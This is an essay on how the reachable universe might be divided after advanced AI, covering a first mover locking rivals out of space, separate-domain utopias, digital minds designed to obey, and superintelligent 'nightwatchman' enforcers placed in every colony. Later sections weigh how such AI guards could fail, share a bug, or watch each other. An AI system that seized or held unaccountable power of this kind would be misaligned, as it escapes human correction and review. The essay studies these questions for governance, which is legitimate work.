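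Stone makes a similar case in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, where the competition moves from Earth to the solar system and then to the stars. He thinks the second stage decides the outcome, because Earth's entire economy couldn't compete with a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of solar collectors around the Sun, and so whoever owns the swarm controls the future. The physics supports him, since the Sun puts out more than two billion times as much light as reaches Earth. Even 1% of a complete swarm would collect over 20 million times what Earth receives. Winning on Earth matters mainly for reaching the swarm first or keeping rivals away from it.

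It is less clear that anyone could keep rivals away. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, consider two ways to try. A leader could occupy the best orbits and the best sites on the Moon, but this would add only about $49–73 billion to the cost of a rival's project of about $1 trillion. Or it could use satellites armed with interceptors to shoot down other countries' rockets during launch. They estimate this system would cost $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years, which the United States could afford. Rivals could respond by launching too many rockets at once, attacking the satellites or threatening war on Earth.

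Stone and colleagues put the chance that the leader gains complete domination at about 5%. They give about 85% to a large lead that still lets a well-resourced rival catch up, and 10% to a future in which space leaves the balance of power on Earth roughly as it is. These figures are guesses, but 5% is a lot for an outcome this consequential. A large lead would matter even if rivals could catch up, because whoever held it when governments negotiated the division of the stars could demand more than 1%.

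Some of the necessary equipment already exists or is being developed. *The tragedy of the orbital commons* (Salter, 2026) reports that the US Air Force secretary said on 14 September 2026 that the country now had weapons in orbit. SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, according to Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), though Avi Parrack, one of the speakers, expects the country to build the means to lock rivals out but not use them. The American government appears to be open about wanting permanent superiority in space, judging by the headline of Dinner (2026), *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*.

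The AI Futures Project's supplement proposes that every probe sent to another star system carry an enforcer, a superintelligence that would stop the colony from launching probes at other people's property. In the main scenario, humans hand nuclear weapons and the other ultimate levers of power to AI systems by about 2040, once they are very certain that these systems are aligned. A president could still decide policy but could not use the weapons for a coup. But both safeguards would have to be in place before anyone gains control of the solar system. A country that already had most of the Sun's energy could refuse to let its probes carry an enforcer, or insist on writing the enforcer's instructions itself.

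### How a 1% share stays at 1%

Someone with 1% of everything can keep that share steady under conditions that are demanding but don't all have to last for ever.

Their growth has to stay close to everyone else's until nothing is left to claim. For the share to remain below 2%, the lead d multiplied by the number of years has to stay under about 0.7. If people use up the Sun's output in 44 years, the lead can be at most about 1.6 percentage points a year. After that, the frontier grows too slowly for a lead to matter much, and if people have assigned every star in advance, a lead doesn't matter at all.

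The holder must also be unable to buy more than they sell, either because the law limits holdings or because other people want to keep what they have. This limit must last as long as there is a market, though distance alone will shrink the market. A buyer in the Milky Way who wants a galaxy near Andromeda has to wait five million years for a reply to an offer. Elections across such distances would be just as slow, so the danger of owners creating voters exists mainly while most people still live within reach of one legislature. During that time, owners must be unable to create extra voters unless votes can't transfer property.

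Finally, for a share to stay separate from control over the future, nobody can have both the means and a reason to conquer. That includes the 1% holder's neighbours, who could otherwise take some of the holder's share. Among distant stars, preventing conquest may require little more than strong defences and owners who aren't fanatics. In the solar system, where rivals are only light-minutes or light-hours apart and one of them might control most of the sunlight, it requires an authority stronger than any single owner.

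Premise 5 is therefore most likely to be true early on and within the solar system, during the few decades when the Sun's energy can still be claimed, markets and elections still reach everyone, and no enforcer has left for other stars. A share that is still 1% at the end of that period has a good chance of staying at 1%.

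## Proposals to let each group run its own values on its own share

Someone whose share stays at 1% has no power over the other 99%, but still decides what happens inside the 1%. Several writers think this could be acceptable. A *separate-domains proposal* would let each group use its own share according to its own values, within common limits. Such plans accept that whoever holds a galaxy will control how it is used, and they try to make that control harmless instead of reducing the galaxy to mere wealth.

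To test these proposals, suppose someone holds 1% of the reachable universe, about 200 million galaxies, and founds a strict religious society there, with a billion new digital minds who share the creed and agents who enforce it. At 20 watts each, the settlers need 20 gigawatts, about one part in 20 quadrillion of the Sun's output, and there is a whole galaxy for every five of them, so nobody will go short of anything unless the founder wants them to. The important questions are what the founder may do to the settlers and what they can do about it.

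Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, reviews what people interested in AI alignment and effective altruism have written about a good future after advanced AI, and finds that Robert Nozick's half-century-old framework for utopia is arguably the closest thing they have to a consensus.

### Nozick's imagined worlds

Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, set out the plan in *A Framework for Utopia*, the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). To show how much people differ, he names three dozen, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asks whether any one kind of society could be best for them all. He finds that impossible to believe, so he looks for an arrangement that could be best for each person separately.

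The thought experiment goes like this. You imagine a world to live in, with whatever inhabitants you like, and it comes into being. Every rational creature in it has the same power. They can stay, or they can leave for worlds of their own, whose inhabitants can leave in turn. Nozick calls a world stable if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world that they would rather live in. (A world that stops some of its inhabitants from leaving is an "east-berlin".)

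You can't exploit people in a stable world. Suppose you are king of a world with ten farmers, who each grow 12 sacks of grain a year and give you five. Without you and your clever irrigation they would grow ten each. They can imagine the same world minus you, in which they would keep ten sacks instead of seven, so they leave. If you had taken no more than two sacks each, they would have had no reason to go. In general, the others will keep you, or let you in, only if

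U(with you) ≥ U(without you),

where U is how well off they are. Other worlds could use your irrigation too, and they would bid against one another for you until you received about as much as your presence adds. Nozick concludes that in a stable world everyone gets their marginal contribution, as workers do in economists' model of a competitive market, unless they all accept some other rule for sharing.

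But you made these farmers, and you could have made farmers who want nothing more than to give you all their grain. They would never leave, because no other world would look better to them. Nozick forbids this. His rule is that you may not describe a world in such a way that its inhabitants are bound to want most to live there, or to want to live with a certain person and do whatever that person says. You could get round this by giving the inhabitants a childhood that conditions them to obey, so Nozick also excludes any description that you know will cause such wants. He exempts causes you don't know about, since you can't exploit those.

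The ban leaves some room for abuse, because you may still imagine people who all accept a general principle that happens to favour you. Nozick admits that this principle could be atrocious.

### The framework once people can make minds

In the real world, communities take the place of imagined worlds. Anyone may found a community, recruit members, join one that accepts them, or leave. A central authority stops communities from invading one another, settles their disputes and enforces the right to leave. Nozick wants the authority to do little else, but the communities can be as strict as they like. They may restrict which books circulate or how people behave sexually, and a kibbutz may forbid its members to keep private earnings.

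Nozick lists four ways in which reality falls short of the thought experiment. People can't create the companions they would like, communities get in one another's way, moving and finding out about other places are costly, and some communities will keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. In 1974, the first looked like a plain fact about the world, and because nobody could design people, the framework didn't need a ban on designing their wants. Digital minds would make such design possible, giving the founder of the religious society the power that Nozick gave his imaginers. But the framework lacks the rule he used in the thought experiment to limit that power.

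Nozick's distinction between communities and nations might help the settlers a little. He thinks a nation should let people opt out of its rules where it can, but a small community need not, because people in a face-to-face community can't avoid seeing nonconformists and because its members may own the land jointly. He expects these two reasons to go together, but in the founder's galaxies they don't. A billion minds spread over 200 million galaxies are not a face-to-face community, but a single person owns all the ground, and Nozick lets private owners regulate their premises as they choose. So the founder must let settlers give up the creed without leaving home if face-to-face contact is the reason that matters, but can throw them out if ownership is.

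Nozick would also let people sell themselves into slavery, but adds that "some things individuals may choose for themselves, no one may choose for another." This seems fairly clearly to rule out choosing somebody's deepest loyalties before they exist. Nozick also says that if everybody signed away their freedom, the framework would start working again once the next generation came of age. If everybody were a digital mind that never died and had no children, there would be no next generation to restart it.

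### Islands with and without a ruler

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would do without the central authority. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argues that freedom of association is the basic principle of a free society. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the liberal society in the title's image is the sea, and the associations are islands that people create and move between. Members set their island's rules and can enforce them, and those who won't comply leave or face exclusion. The islands themselves needn't be liberal, because Kukathas wants people to be able to live by their consciences even if they don't value freedom.

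According to *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021), Kukathas limits a community's authority over its members only by banning slavery and physical coercion and by protecting their freedom to leave. He concedes that his system could leave children at the mercy of their groups, and that practices as bad as female genital mutilation could go on inside it. He accepts this because he thinks the alternative is to let a state decide what is right for people who disagree about right and wrong, and he trusts that even less.

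Kukathas gives the example of Fatima, a wife and mother in a village who doesn't want to live anywhere else. Nobody would stop her from leaving. Kukathas considers her free even if she doesn't know she could leave, because she hasn't rejected the life she has. On this view, the founder's billion believers would be free too.

Scott Alexander's version, in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), brings back a central government. A wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and offers a free galleon to any group big enough to start a colony. Conservatives found one that bans sexual deviancy, social justice activists found one that bans slurs, and some people who want to lose weight found one that bans leaving an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. The central government, UniGov, has an army to prevent invasions and cross-border pollution. It also lets each island decide how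 much to hear from the others, and stops anyone from broadcasting to people who don't want to listen.

UniGov's most important job is to look after children. Alexander imagines an atheist lesbian daughter born to conservative Christian settlers. She can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket to another island, and if anyone threatens her or her family for doing so, UniGov burns that person's city. Because a child may not know that she can leave, or may feel too guilty to try, a UniGov representative must teach every child a class about the other islands and how to get to the embassy. Anyone with no particular destination can go to the capital. Dissenters with enough support can get a galleon and look for empty land.

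Alexander accepts less tolerance than Kukathas in exchange for a right of exit that more people could use. He still doubted that many would use it, since Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, and few do so for political reasons. He also thought the plan impractical on Earth because there was no frontier left to settle. Space has a frontier, but only until owners have divided it. If every galaxy already belongs to somebody, the founder's dissenters can have a ship but nowhere to settle, so the plan would need a reserve of unowned stars within reach of every domain.

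### Whether anyone could leave

All these plans rely on a *right of exit*, which means that inhabitants are both allowed and actually able to leave one domain for another. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), the feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that the right is worth little without the ability. She was thinking of girls in patriarchal cultures and religions, who often get less schooling than their brothers, marry young and learn to think of themselves as subordinate to men. As a result, the people with the best reasons to leave are often the least able to. Many of these girls can hardly imagine leaving everyone they know, and Okin thought they should be able to get fair treatment without leaving.

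Baccarini and Perhat make a similar objection by changing Kukathas's example. Their Meliha lives as Fatima does but hates it. At first she stays because she doesn't know that women live differently elsewhere. Then they suppose that she does know, but would probably die on the journey, and that if she survived she would have no skills for life outside. In every version she lives against her conscience, though nobody coerces her. Kukathas can reply that every choice means giving something up, and that an employer who raises your pay gives you more to lose by quitting but doesn't wrong you. But the comparison seems to fail, because a pay rise leaves a person with good options, whereas Meliha's community has deliberately left her with only miserable ones.

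Nozick's stability test fails for the same reason. Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that a community that nobody leaves is a utopia for its members only if they would stay even if moving were free and nobody coerced them. Otherwise they may all be stuck somewhere they think is second-rate.

How far settlers would have to travel to live under different rule depends a good deal on how the owners' shares are arranged. If the founder's 1% were a single ball of galaxies, its radius would be about 3.5 billion light years, and a settler at the centre would need at least 3.5 billion years to leave. If all owners' galaxies were mixed together at random, the nearest one under different rule would typically be about ten million light years away. If owners instead held scattered stars within the same galaxies, a dissenter might need to travel only a few light years.

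A digital mind could travel as a signal. At one gigabit per second, sending a 500-terabyte mind would take about six weeks, plus the travel time. But the founder would own the transmitter, and someone at the other end would have to build a receiver and agree to run the mind.

Putting the refuge in the same star system would be much easier. One-millionth of a Sun-like star's output could power 2 × 10¹⁹ minds at 20 watts each, so every inhabited system could hold an equivalent of UniGov's embassy with room for far more refugees than the founder has settlers. The hard part is enforcement, because something must stop the founder from closing the embassy.

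More openness also has risks. Ramsahoye describes two opposite ways a world of many cultures can fail. If the borders are too open, an aggressive culture can spread until no others are left. If they are too closed, nobody can leave their culture, and bad cultures last as long as good ones. Interstellar distance makes the second failure more likely because it isolates settlements even if nobody closes the borders. The ability to manufacture members who already agree with a culture also makes it more likely.

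Those members are the hardest case for Okin's argument. A school, some savings and a safe way out would help Meliha because she already wants a different life, but the founder's believers could have all three and never use them. Alexander's class wouldn't help them either, because they begin existence as devout adults and are never children. To do for them what Okin wanted for girls, outsiders would need a say in how the founder designs them.

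Nozick's ban on designed wants is the only rule in these plans that would do this. Bader suggests a simpler version for the thought experiment, in which the inhabitants are generated at random so that nobody can rig their wants. A founder could do the same with digital minds. Suppose an independent lottery sets the settlers' starting characters, and one in a thousand accepts the founder's creed. To get a billion willing members, the founder would have to create a trillion minds. This would take only about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output, but the founder would have to let the other 999 billion leave, and someone would have to find homes for them. Recruiting people who already exist would be simpler, though few creeds would get a billion volunteers.

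Outsiders can also be wrong about who is oppressed. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, a reply to Okin, describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear the headscarf, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys how they expected to be treated. Many French feminists saw only subordination. A neighbour who saw a billion slaves in the founder's galaxies might be making the same mistake, although the founder owned the factory that made those people, and no imam had made the girls.

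Rescue and exit may not be the only options. Zucker (2022) argues in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* that scholars end up choosing between the two because they overlook the state's own role in making women and girls within minorities vulnerable. In space, whoever grants the founder 200 million galaxies greatly influences what happens there. They could attach conditions to the grant before any settler exists, which would be much easier than a rescue.

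### A universe for each person

In *Personal Universes* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, proposes giving every person a separate simulated world that suits that person's values alone. This is meant to avoid a problem in aligning AI with humanity. Even if an AI could learn exactly what each person wants, nobody knows how to merge billions of incompatible wishes into a single goal. The worlds would still run on shared computers, which must be secure because anyone who took them over could alter or end all the worlds at once.

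A privately owned simulation comes closer to a true consumption share than any of the other plans. If the other characters in it have no experiences, its owner decides how a computer is used but doesn't rule anyone, and could act as a tyrant in the simulation without hurting anyone.

If the characters are digital minds with experiences, their owner has more complete power over them than any king has had. The plan could avoid this by giving every mind its own universe, including minds created inside a simulation. If the founder created a billion believers, there would then be a billion and one separate universes, and the believers could worship together only by choosing to meet. This is quite close to Nozick's thought experiment, and it would also need his ban, because believers designed to obey would presumably use their universes as the founder told them to.

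The founder might not want a universe full of scenery anyway, since someone who thinks God wants a billion worshippers won't settle for the appearance of them. Earlier in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, and argued that many would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. Personal universes would work well for people who want experiences, but not for people who want something to be true of the world outside their own heads.

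### Near stars for some values, far galaxies for others

Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* divides resources among values instead of people. Nardo calls some values mundane, such as raising children, going to parties at the weekend and not making a fool of oneself. These are saturating wants, mostly about the near future and the physical world close to Earth. Exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, are linear wants that can be satisfied by good things happening anywhere and at any time. Most people hold some of each. The plan gives nearby resources to the mundane values and distant galaxies to the exotic ones, in concentric shells around Earth.

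Nardo describes ten layers but warns against taking them too seriously. In the innermost, people still drive to school and hold ordinary jobs, but there is no factory farming or extreme poverty. In successive layers further out, people live for centuries, then get new bodies, then move into simulations. The eighth layer is for beings whose welfare is as high as possible, perhaps vast numbers of tiny minds in constant euphoria. The ninth is "sludge", matter arranged to maximise something valuable, possibly with nobody to experience it.

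Nardo puts the likelihood of something like this at about 5%, from four premises:

| Premise | What it claims | Probability | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient allocation | Resources go to the values that care about them most | 75% | Humanity dies out before dividing anything |
| Value composition | Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence at the time | 50% | One side, or a misaligned AI, takes everything |
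| Resource compatibility | The two kinds of value still want different resources | 45% | Mundane values come to want galaxies too |
| Persistence | The division lasts | 30% | Someone breaks the agreement or attacks |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 5.1%, a calculation that Nardo calls naive. It is valid only if each figure is the probability of that premise given the ones above it. The persistence premise lowers the total most. If people were certain to be able to make the division permanent, the total would rise to about 17%.

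The first premise gets the highest figure because quite different processes lead to the same division. Mundane values would sell distant galaxies in a market, decline to fight over them in a war, and trade them away in a negotiation. Nardo gives an example of the last. Let x be the fraction of nearby resources that goes to the exotic side, and y the fraction of distant ones. Suppose each side cares a hundred times as much about its own kind:

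U(mundane) = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

U(exotic) = x + 100y

If the two sides split everything equally, each gets 50.5 points. If the mundane side takes all the nearby resources and the exotic side all the distant ones, each gets 100 out of a possible 101. Even a side strong enough to take everything would gain only one more point by doing so, and a fairly weak preference for peace might outweigh that. The example assumes that the two sides care about different things, which is the third premise. Nardo thinks this premise is slightly more likely to be false than true.

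An objection is that one side gets 99% of the stars, and Nardo admits that taking nearly all of them "isn't nice". But Nardo argues that counting stars is a poor way to measure fairness. The exotic side considers 99% of the cosmos 99% as good as all of it, and the mundane side can get 99% of what it wants from the remaining 1%. Economists stopped measuring value by the labour or gold in things, and Nardo doubts that measuring it by stars would work any better.

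The answer works as far as enjoyment goes, because people who want an ordinary life and get one have lost nothing they could have used. But the side with 99% of the stars also decides what nearly all of the future contains and who lives in it. Some people who have no use for a galaxy still care what happens there and would like a say. The split could be even more lopsided. William MacAskill, whom Nardo quotes, imagines one group keeping the Milky Way and another taking every other galaxy that people can reach, which would leave the first group with about one part in 20 billion.

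Leaving would also be difficult. Nardo wants firewalls that stop information from flowing inwards, because people might struggle to care about ordinary life if they knew what was going on further out. People in the inner layers would then be free to leave but wouldn't know there was anywhere to go. To make up for this, they could move outwards when they die, unless they would reject it on reflection, but they would learn only then that they could have left earlier.

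### What each plan leaves the founder

*Stratified Utopia* doesn't have an obvious place for the founder. A society of exactly a billion believers needs only limited resources, so it could live near Earth on its 20 gigawatts and give up all 200 million galaxies. It would have another reason to stay close if its creed revered Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges. But a founder who wants as many believers as possible belongs in the outer shells, so the plan would place the most ambitious founders where it is hardest to leave.

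In the table, the founder has gone ahead with the whole share and a billion minds designed to believe, wherever the plan allows it.

| Plan | Control over use | Jurisdiction over the believers | Political influence | Power over other shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's imagined worlds | Yes, but the founder may not design the believers to stay | Only over those who would rather stay than go anywhere else | None, as there is no common government | None |
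| Nozick's framework | Yes | Almost complete, apart from the right to leave | Unclear, as Nozick doesn't say who would choose the central authority | No, the authority prevents invasions |
| Kukathas's archipelago | Yes | Almost complete, apart from slavery and physical coercion | None, as nobody rules the whole | Forbidden, but with no single authority to prevent it |
| Alexander's Archipelago | Yes, if it does no harm to other islands | Large over adults, smaller over children | Depends on who runs UniGov | No, UniGov has the army |
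| Personal universes | Yes, within one simulation | None over scenery, or over minds with universes of their own | None, unless the founder helps to run the computers | None while the computers are secure |
| Stratified utopia | Yes, in the shells that suit the founder's values | No limit specified | Some, when people agree on the division | None while the division lasts |

Every plan lets the founder control how the share is used, as separate-domains proposals intend. The plans differ most over jurisdiction, the founder's rule over other minds in the share. Those that could work among real galaxies limit it mainly by letting residents leave, but that limit is almost worthless if the share holds a billion minds who will never want to leave. Only two plans could substantially limit the founder's jurisdiction: a thought experiment and a set of simulations in which nobody has to live with anyone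 else.

Kukathas's plan may also be less stable than the last column suggests. His islands are supposed to tolerate one another, and on Earth an intolerant island would face many others of about the same size. But a founder with 1% of everything has two million times as much as a holder with a hundred galaxies.

### Neighbours who object

Even if some common authority ensures that the founder's believers can leave and that the founder never bothers anyone outside, some of the neighbours will still be unhappy. They think the believers are slaves or the creed is blasphemy, and it makes no difference to them that this happens across a border.

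Nozick sorts utopians by how they feel about other people's communities. Existential utopians want their own kind of community to exist and don't mind what others do. Missionary utopians hope to persuade everybody to join them. Imperialistic utopians are willing to force people. Nozick's framework, which lets each group run its own community, suits the first group entirely and the second well enough. He accepts that it will disappoint the third, since some people are satisfied only if others aren't. Bader gives a more careful version of the argument. A framework can in principle satisfy everyone's wishes about their own community at once, but not everyone's wishes about other people's communities, because granting one person's wish often means refusing another's. Imperialists can therefore have a community run entirely on imperialist principles, as long as they don't impose it on anyone else.

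This is a good reason for ignoring a neighbour who simply wants everyone to pray the same way, but it is much less convincing when the neighbour is worried about the people living in the other community. An abolitionist in Boston in 1850 and a planter who wanted runaway slaves returned both had wishes about other people's communities, but few people now think that both wishes should have been ignored. Nozick sees the difficulty himself, writing that friends of liberty never thought America's existence made the practices of Czarist Russia legitimate.

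If groups object strongly enough to each other's values, any division can leave at least one of them worse off than if the universe were empty. Suppose a group gains one point for each 1% of the universe that it runs and loses three for each 1% that a rival runs. If they divide everything equally, the group scores 50 − 150, or −100, while an empty universe would score zero. The group would need more than three-quarters of the universe to score above zero, and if the rival feels the same way, both can't have that much. A reader of *Stratified Utopia* raised a similar case, in which one person sees the natural world as full of suffering and another sees life under the complete management of AI as torture. Each would be appalled by the other's ideal world, however far away it was.

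Nardo replied that such conflicts are possible but rare among the values people actually hold, and that those most troubled by suffering in nature tend to care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. Nardo thought disputes over sacred places were more common. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if someone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. Dividing up the galaxies would not help with this dispute, because both groups want the same site.

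It is hard to know how rare the wider conflicts would be. Most people today tolerate a great deal that they dislike in foreign countries, but they also know that they could do little about it, and the harm any government can do is limited to one planet. A founder with 200 million galaxies could do as much harm as all the tyrants in history combined, using only a tiny fraction of them. Some neighbours might accept compensation, or pay the founder to change the rules. Those who object on the believers' behalf would want to know whether any such deal made the believers better off. A firewall would keep the news from these neighbours but would not address their objection, which is to how the believers are treated.

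## Common rules inside private shares, and who enforces them

Everyone who proposes separate domains wants some rules to apply in all of them. Even Kukathas, who would do without a central authority, wants some things banned everywhere. The proposals keep common rules few so that groups can live as they like, but somebody still has to enforce them, and enforcement is most of the difficulty at interstellar distances.

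### Harms that strong defences don't stop

If defence dominance holds, owners have little to fear from one another's armies. Forethought argues in its August 2026 essay on nightwatchmen that they would still need common rules, because a single star system that nobody can conquer could do enormous damage.

The owner of a private share could join a wasteful race for unclaimed resources, burning up stars to push probes a little closer to light speed. Nobody knows how bad this would be, because it depends on whether anyone could harvest most of a star's energy quickly enough to accelerate probes with it.

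A reckless owner might also destroy everyone else, for instance by triggering vacuum decay, and nobody would be left to punish the owner afterwards. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that a civilisation with fully mature technology could trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

Mass suffering inside one share is a reason for common rules even if it doesn't affect the neighbours. An owner could cause suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming. Strong defences make the problem worse because they keep out rescuers as well as conquerors. It is also the harm that bears most directly on consumption shares, because it concerns what owners may do to people who live on their property.

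Forethought thinks that some colonies are statistically bound to go wrong, however unlikely it is for each one, because there will be so many of them and their cultures will drift apart. The argument holds for suffering and for races, where each colony's outcome is roughly independent of the others'. Forethought makes an exception for vacuum decay, since if physics rules it out, no number of colonies will cause it. The argument would also be weaker if the same AI systems ran most colonies, because the colonies would then tend to go wrong together or not at all.

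*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critique of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier case for global surveillance, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is reassuring with a population of eight billion, but the light of a galaxy like ours could power 5 × 10³⁵ minds. If only one in 10²⁴ of those minds wanted to destroy everything, there would be 500 billion that did. Most would have no access to the necessary equipment, but someone would have to enforce that.

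### A guard on every probe

Nozick used "nightwatchman state" to mean a government that only protects people's rights and enforces their contracts. A *nightwatchman* in space would be a superintelligent enforcer, placed in every settled system to uphold a short list of common rules. *AI 2040*'s supplement on space governance mentions the idea in passing, and Forethought develops it in more detail.

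People would first have to agree on the nightwatchman's design and rules, which might mean delaying the first probes. A nightwatchman sent later might never catch up with an unguarded colony, or the colony might be too strong for it to control. Slow probes that can't copy themselves could safely go without a nightwatchman, but nobody yet knows how capable a probe has to be before it becomes dangerous.

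On arrival, the nightwatchman would become and remain stronger than anything else in the colony. It would monitor industrial growth and the creation of any new superintelligence, which would have to be either loyal to the nightwatchman or unable to interfere with it. With this much power, it might rarely need to use force. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an earlier plan to have a superintelligence keep the peace on Earth, gives the example of a country preparing an invasion. The AI would tell the country that the attempt will fail. If the country went ahead anyway, the AI would destroy its weapons without hurting anyone.

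No probe could leave a colony without its own copy of the nightwatchman. If the first probes from Earth carry one and every copy enforces this rule, every later colony will have one too. A single probe launched without a copy could found a colony that has no nightwatchman, and that colony could then found any number of others without one. The nightwatchman would also stop probes that broke any rules people had made against racing.

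Inside the colony, it would prevent forbidden activities, so it or a trusted delegate would probably need to be able to inspect how people use computers and other resources. It could also enforce contracts between star systems and perhaps collect taxes for shared purposes.

If everyone voted to add a prohibition, or scientists found a new way to destroy the universe, a legitimate authority would send updated rules to every nightwatchman. Forethought expects few surprises about physics, because people will probably have learned most of it before they leave the solar system. The expansion of space would eventually cut distant colonies off from updates. Once people had settled every reachable star and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off.

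### One failure in 2 × 10²¹ systems

Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be 100% reliable, by which it means that the expected number of failures, over all colonies and the whole future, should be far below one. Twenty billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each contain 2 × 10²¹ stars. If people settle all of them and each nightwatchman has a chance p of ever failing, the expected number of failures is 2 × 10²¹ × p. This is less than one only if

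p < 1 / (2 × 10²¹) = 5 × 10⁻²².

That is roughly the chance of tossing 71 heads in a row. It covers the nightwatchman's entire service, so if that lasted ten billion years, the chance of failure in any one year would have to be below 5 × 10⁻³². An expected count of one failure is also far too high, because it leaves a 63% chance that at least one system fails. To cut that chance to 1%, p would have to be about 5 × 10⁻²⁴.

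A failure does no harm unless someone exploits it, so the target is easier to reach if few colonies would try. If only one in a million ever did, a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ would be low enough. Backups also help a great deal. Three guards that each fail once in 100 million times would all fail together only once in 10²⁴ times, if their failures are independent.

Forethought's own objection is that a bug shared by all the nightwatchmen would endanger every settled system at once, since each nightwatchman is stronger than everything around it. Forethought suggests using very different designs, but notes that having more designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed.

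Suppose each design has a 0.1% chance of a serious flaw. If every system uses the same design, there is a 0.1% chance that all of them lose protection. If people spread 100 designs evenly among the systems, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one design is flawed, but each flawed design affects only a hundredth of the systems. The expected loss of protection is the same in both cases. For mass suffering, which stays within the system where it happens, spreading the risk looks sensible. But an owner needs only one unguarded system to trigger vacuum decay, so for that threat, using 100 designs is about 95 times as dangerous as using one.

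It might be better to put guards of several designs in every system and let any one of them block a forbidden act. With three designs, the chance that all are flawed falls to one in a billion, if the flaws are independent. However, a guard might also block a launch it should have allowed, and this is about three times as likely with three guards as with one. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* considers having an American and a Chinese AI oversee each other, but leaves open what happens when they disagree.

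Even a tiny failure rate is hard to accept when the harm is suffering. If one nightwatchman in a billion failed, two trillion star systems would be unguarded, and each could run up to 2 × 10²⁵ minds.

### What counts as torture or slavery

The epilogue of *AI 2040* sets out universal rights that apply in everyone's galaxies, including bans on torture and slavery. Readers complained that these bans are poorly defined and insufficient. The supplement partly accepts this criticism. It leaves open which experiences count as negative and whether a bad experience is acceptable if a very good life requires it, and suggests that superintelligence could help find the exact limits. That suggestion assumes superintelligence will be good at moral philosophy, which doesn't follow from its being good at engineering.

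Digital minds make torture harder to define and much easier to hide. A mind that ran 10,000 times as fast as a human could live through ten years of torment in about nine hours, and its owner could then erase its memory or delete it. The victim might also exist only within an AI's thinking, because an AI that predicted someone's reactions by simulating them in enough detail might create a person who suffers. The nightwatchman might do this itself, since the plan for Earth suggests a superintelligence could resolve unclear rules by simulating what a panel of people would agree on.

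The three harms also require very different amounts of surveillance.

| Harm | Who bears it | What a nightwatchman has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| A race for resources | Other owners, and anyone who would have used the stars later | Launches |
| Vacuum decay | Everyone in its path | Probably only very large machines |
| Mass suffering | The owner's own inhabitants | What is running on the owner's computers |

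Bostrom once imagined "freedom tags", surveillance devices that everybody would wear all the time. Forethought hopes that nightwatchmen will need to watch only large industrial technology. Watching only that technology may well be enough to prevent a race or vacuum decay, but not torture, because a computer that runs one mind might need only 20 watts. If nightwatchmen ignored every computer that used less than a gigawatt, an owner could run almost 50 million minds on each and power 400 quadrillion of them from one star like the Sun.

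Forethought partly avoids this problem by banning only astronomical suffering, which would take a lot of computers. Its nightwatchmen would then ignore an owner who tortured a thousand people. A ban on all torture, such as the one in *AI 2040*, would protect those people, but enforcing it would mean inspecting every computer that could run a mind.

Slavery raises another difficulty, because owners could build minds that enjoy serving them. Whether a ban covers these minds depends on which definition the code uses, and international law already has two that give different answers. The Forced Labour Convention of 1930 defines forced labour as work that people do under threat and have not volunteered for. A believer who wakes up eager to serve the founder of a religious society has volunteered, and nobody has threatened her, so her work is not forced labour. The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines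 a slave as a person over whom someone exercises any of the powers of ownership. If the founder may sell the believer, edit her or switch her off, she is a slave under this definition even if she is happy.

The 1926 definition is clearly better for digital minds. But a founder could comply with it by giving each believer her own computer and power supply, and they might all go on serving as before, because they want nothing else. The ban would still be worth having, since a founder who turned cruel could no longer delete them, and a believer who changed her mind after 10,000 years could act on it. But it wouldn't stop a founder from creating minds that want only to serve. To prevent that, the code would need a rule about how people may design minds, like the one in Nozick's thought experiment.

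Such a rule might also forbid the nightwatchman, a mind built to want one job and to do it for billions of years without being able to resign. If it has experiences, it is an example of what the rule is meant to prevent. Avi Parrack, whom Forethought quotes, suggests that the nightwatchman could consist partly or entirely of narrow programs, which would be less likely to have experiences. It is unclear whether narrow programs could stay ahead of every other superintelligence in a star system.

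The nightwatchman would sometimes have to act against minds that have rights of their own. Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that American law could recognise some AIs as persons with a right to go on existing and still require them to have an off-switch. Permanently deleting such a person might be unlawful, but the law would nearly always permit a reversible suspension that stored their state, if safety required it. A nightwatchman could likewise pause dangerous minds instead of erasing them. But the argument relies on due process, so somebody must be able to review the decision. An appeal from Andromeda to Earth would take five million years, by which time the suspended person's whole society might be gone, so the court would have to be in the same star system.

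### A permanent code and constant inspection

Forethought calls its own plan a lock-in event. A code that was too broad and too hard to change could end moral progress. People could also find loopholes in the code if it was too narrow, or rewrite it for their own purposes if it was too easy to change. Forethought answers that people should settle the code only after careful reflection, and that other plans would lock in more, such as filling the universe with a single kind of pleasure or letting a wise AI make every important decision. A short list of prohibitions leaves people much more freedom than either.

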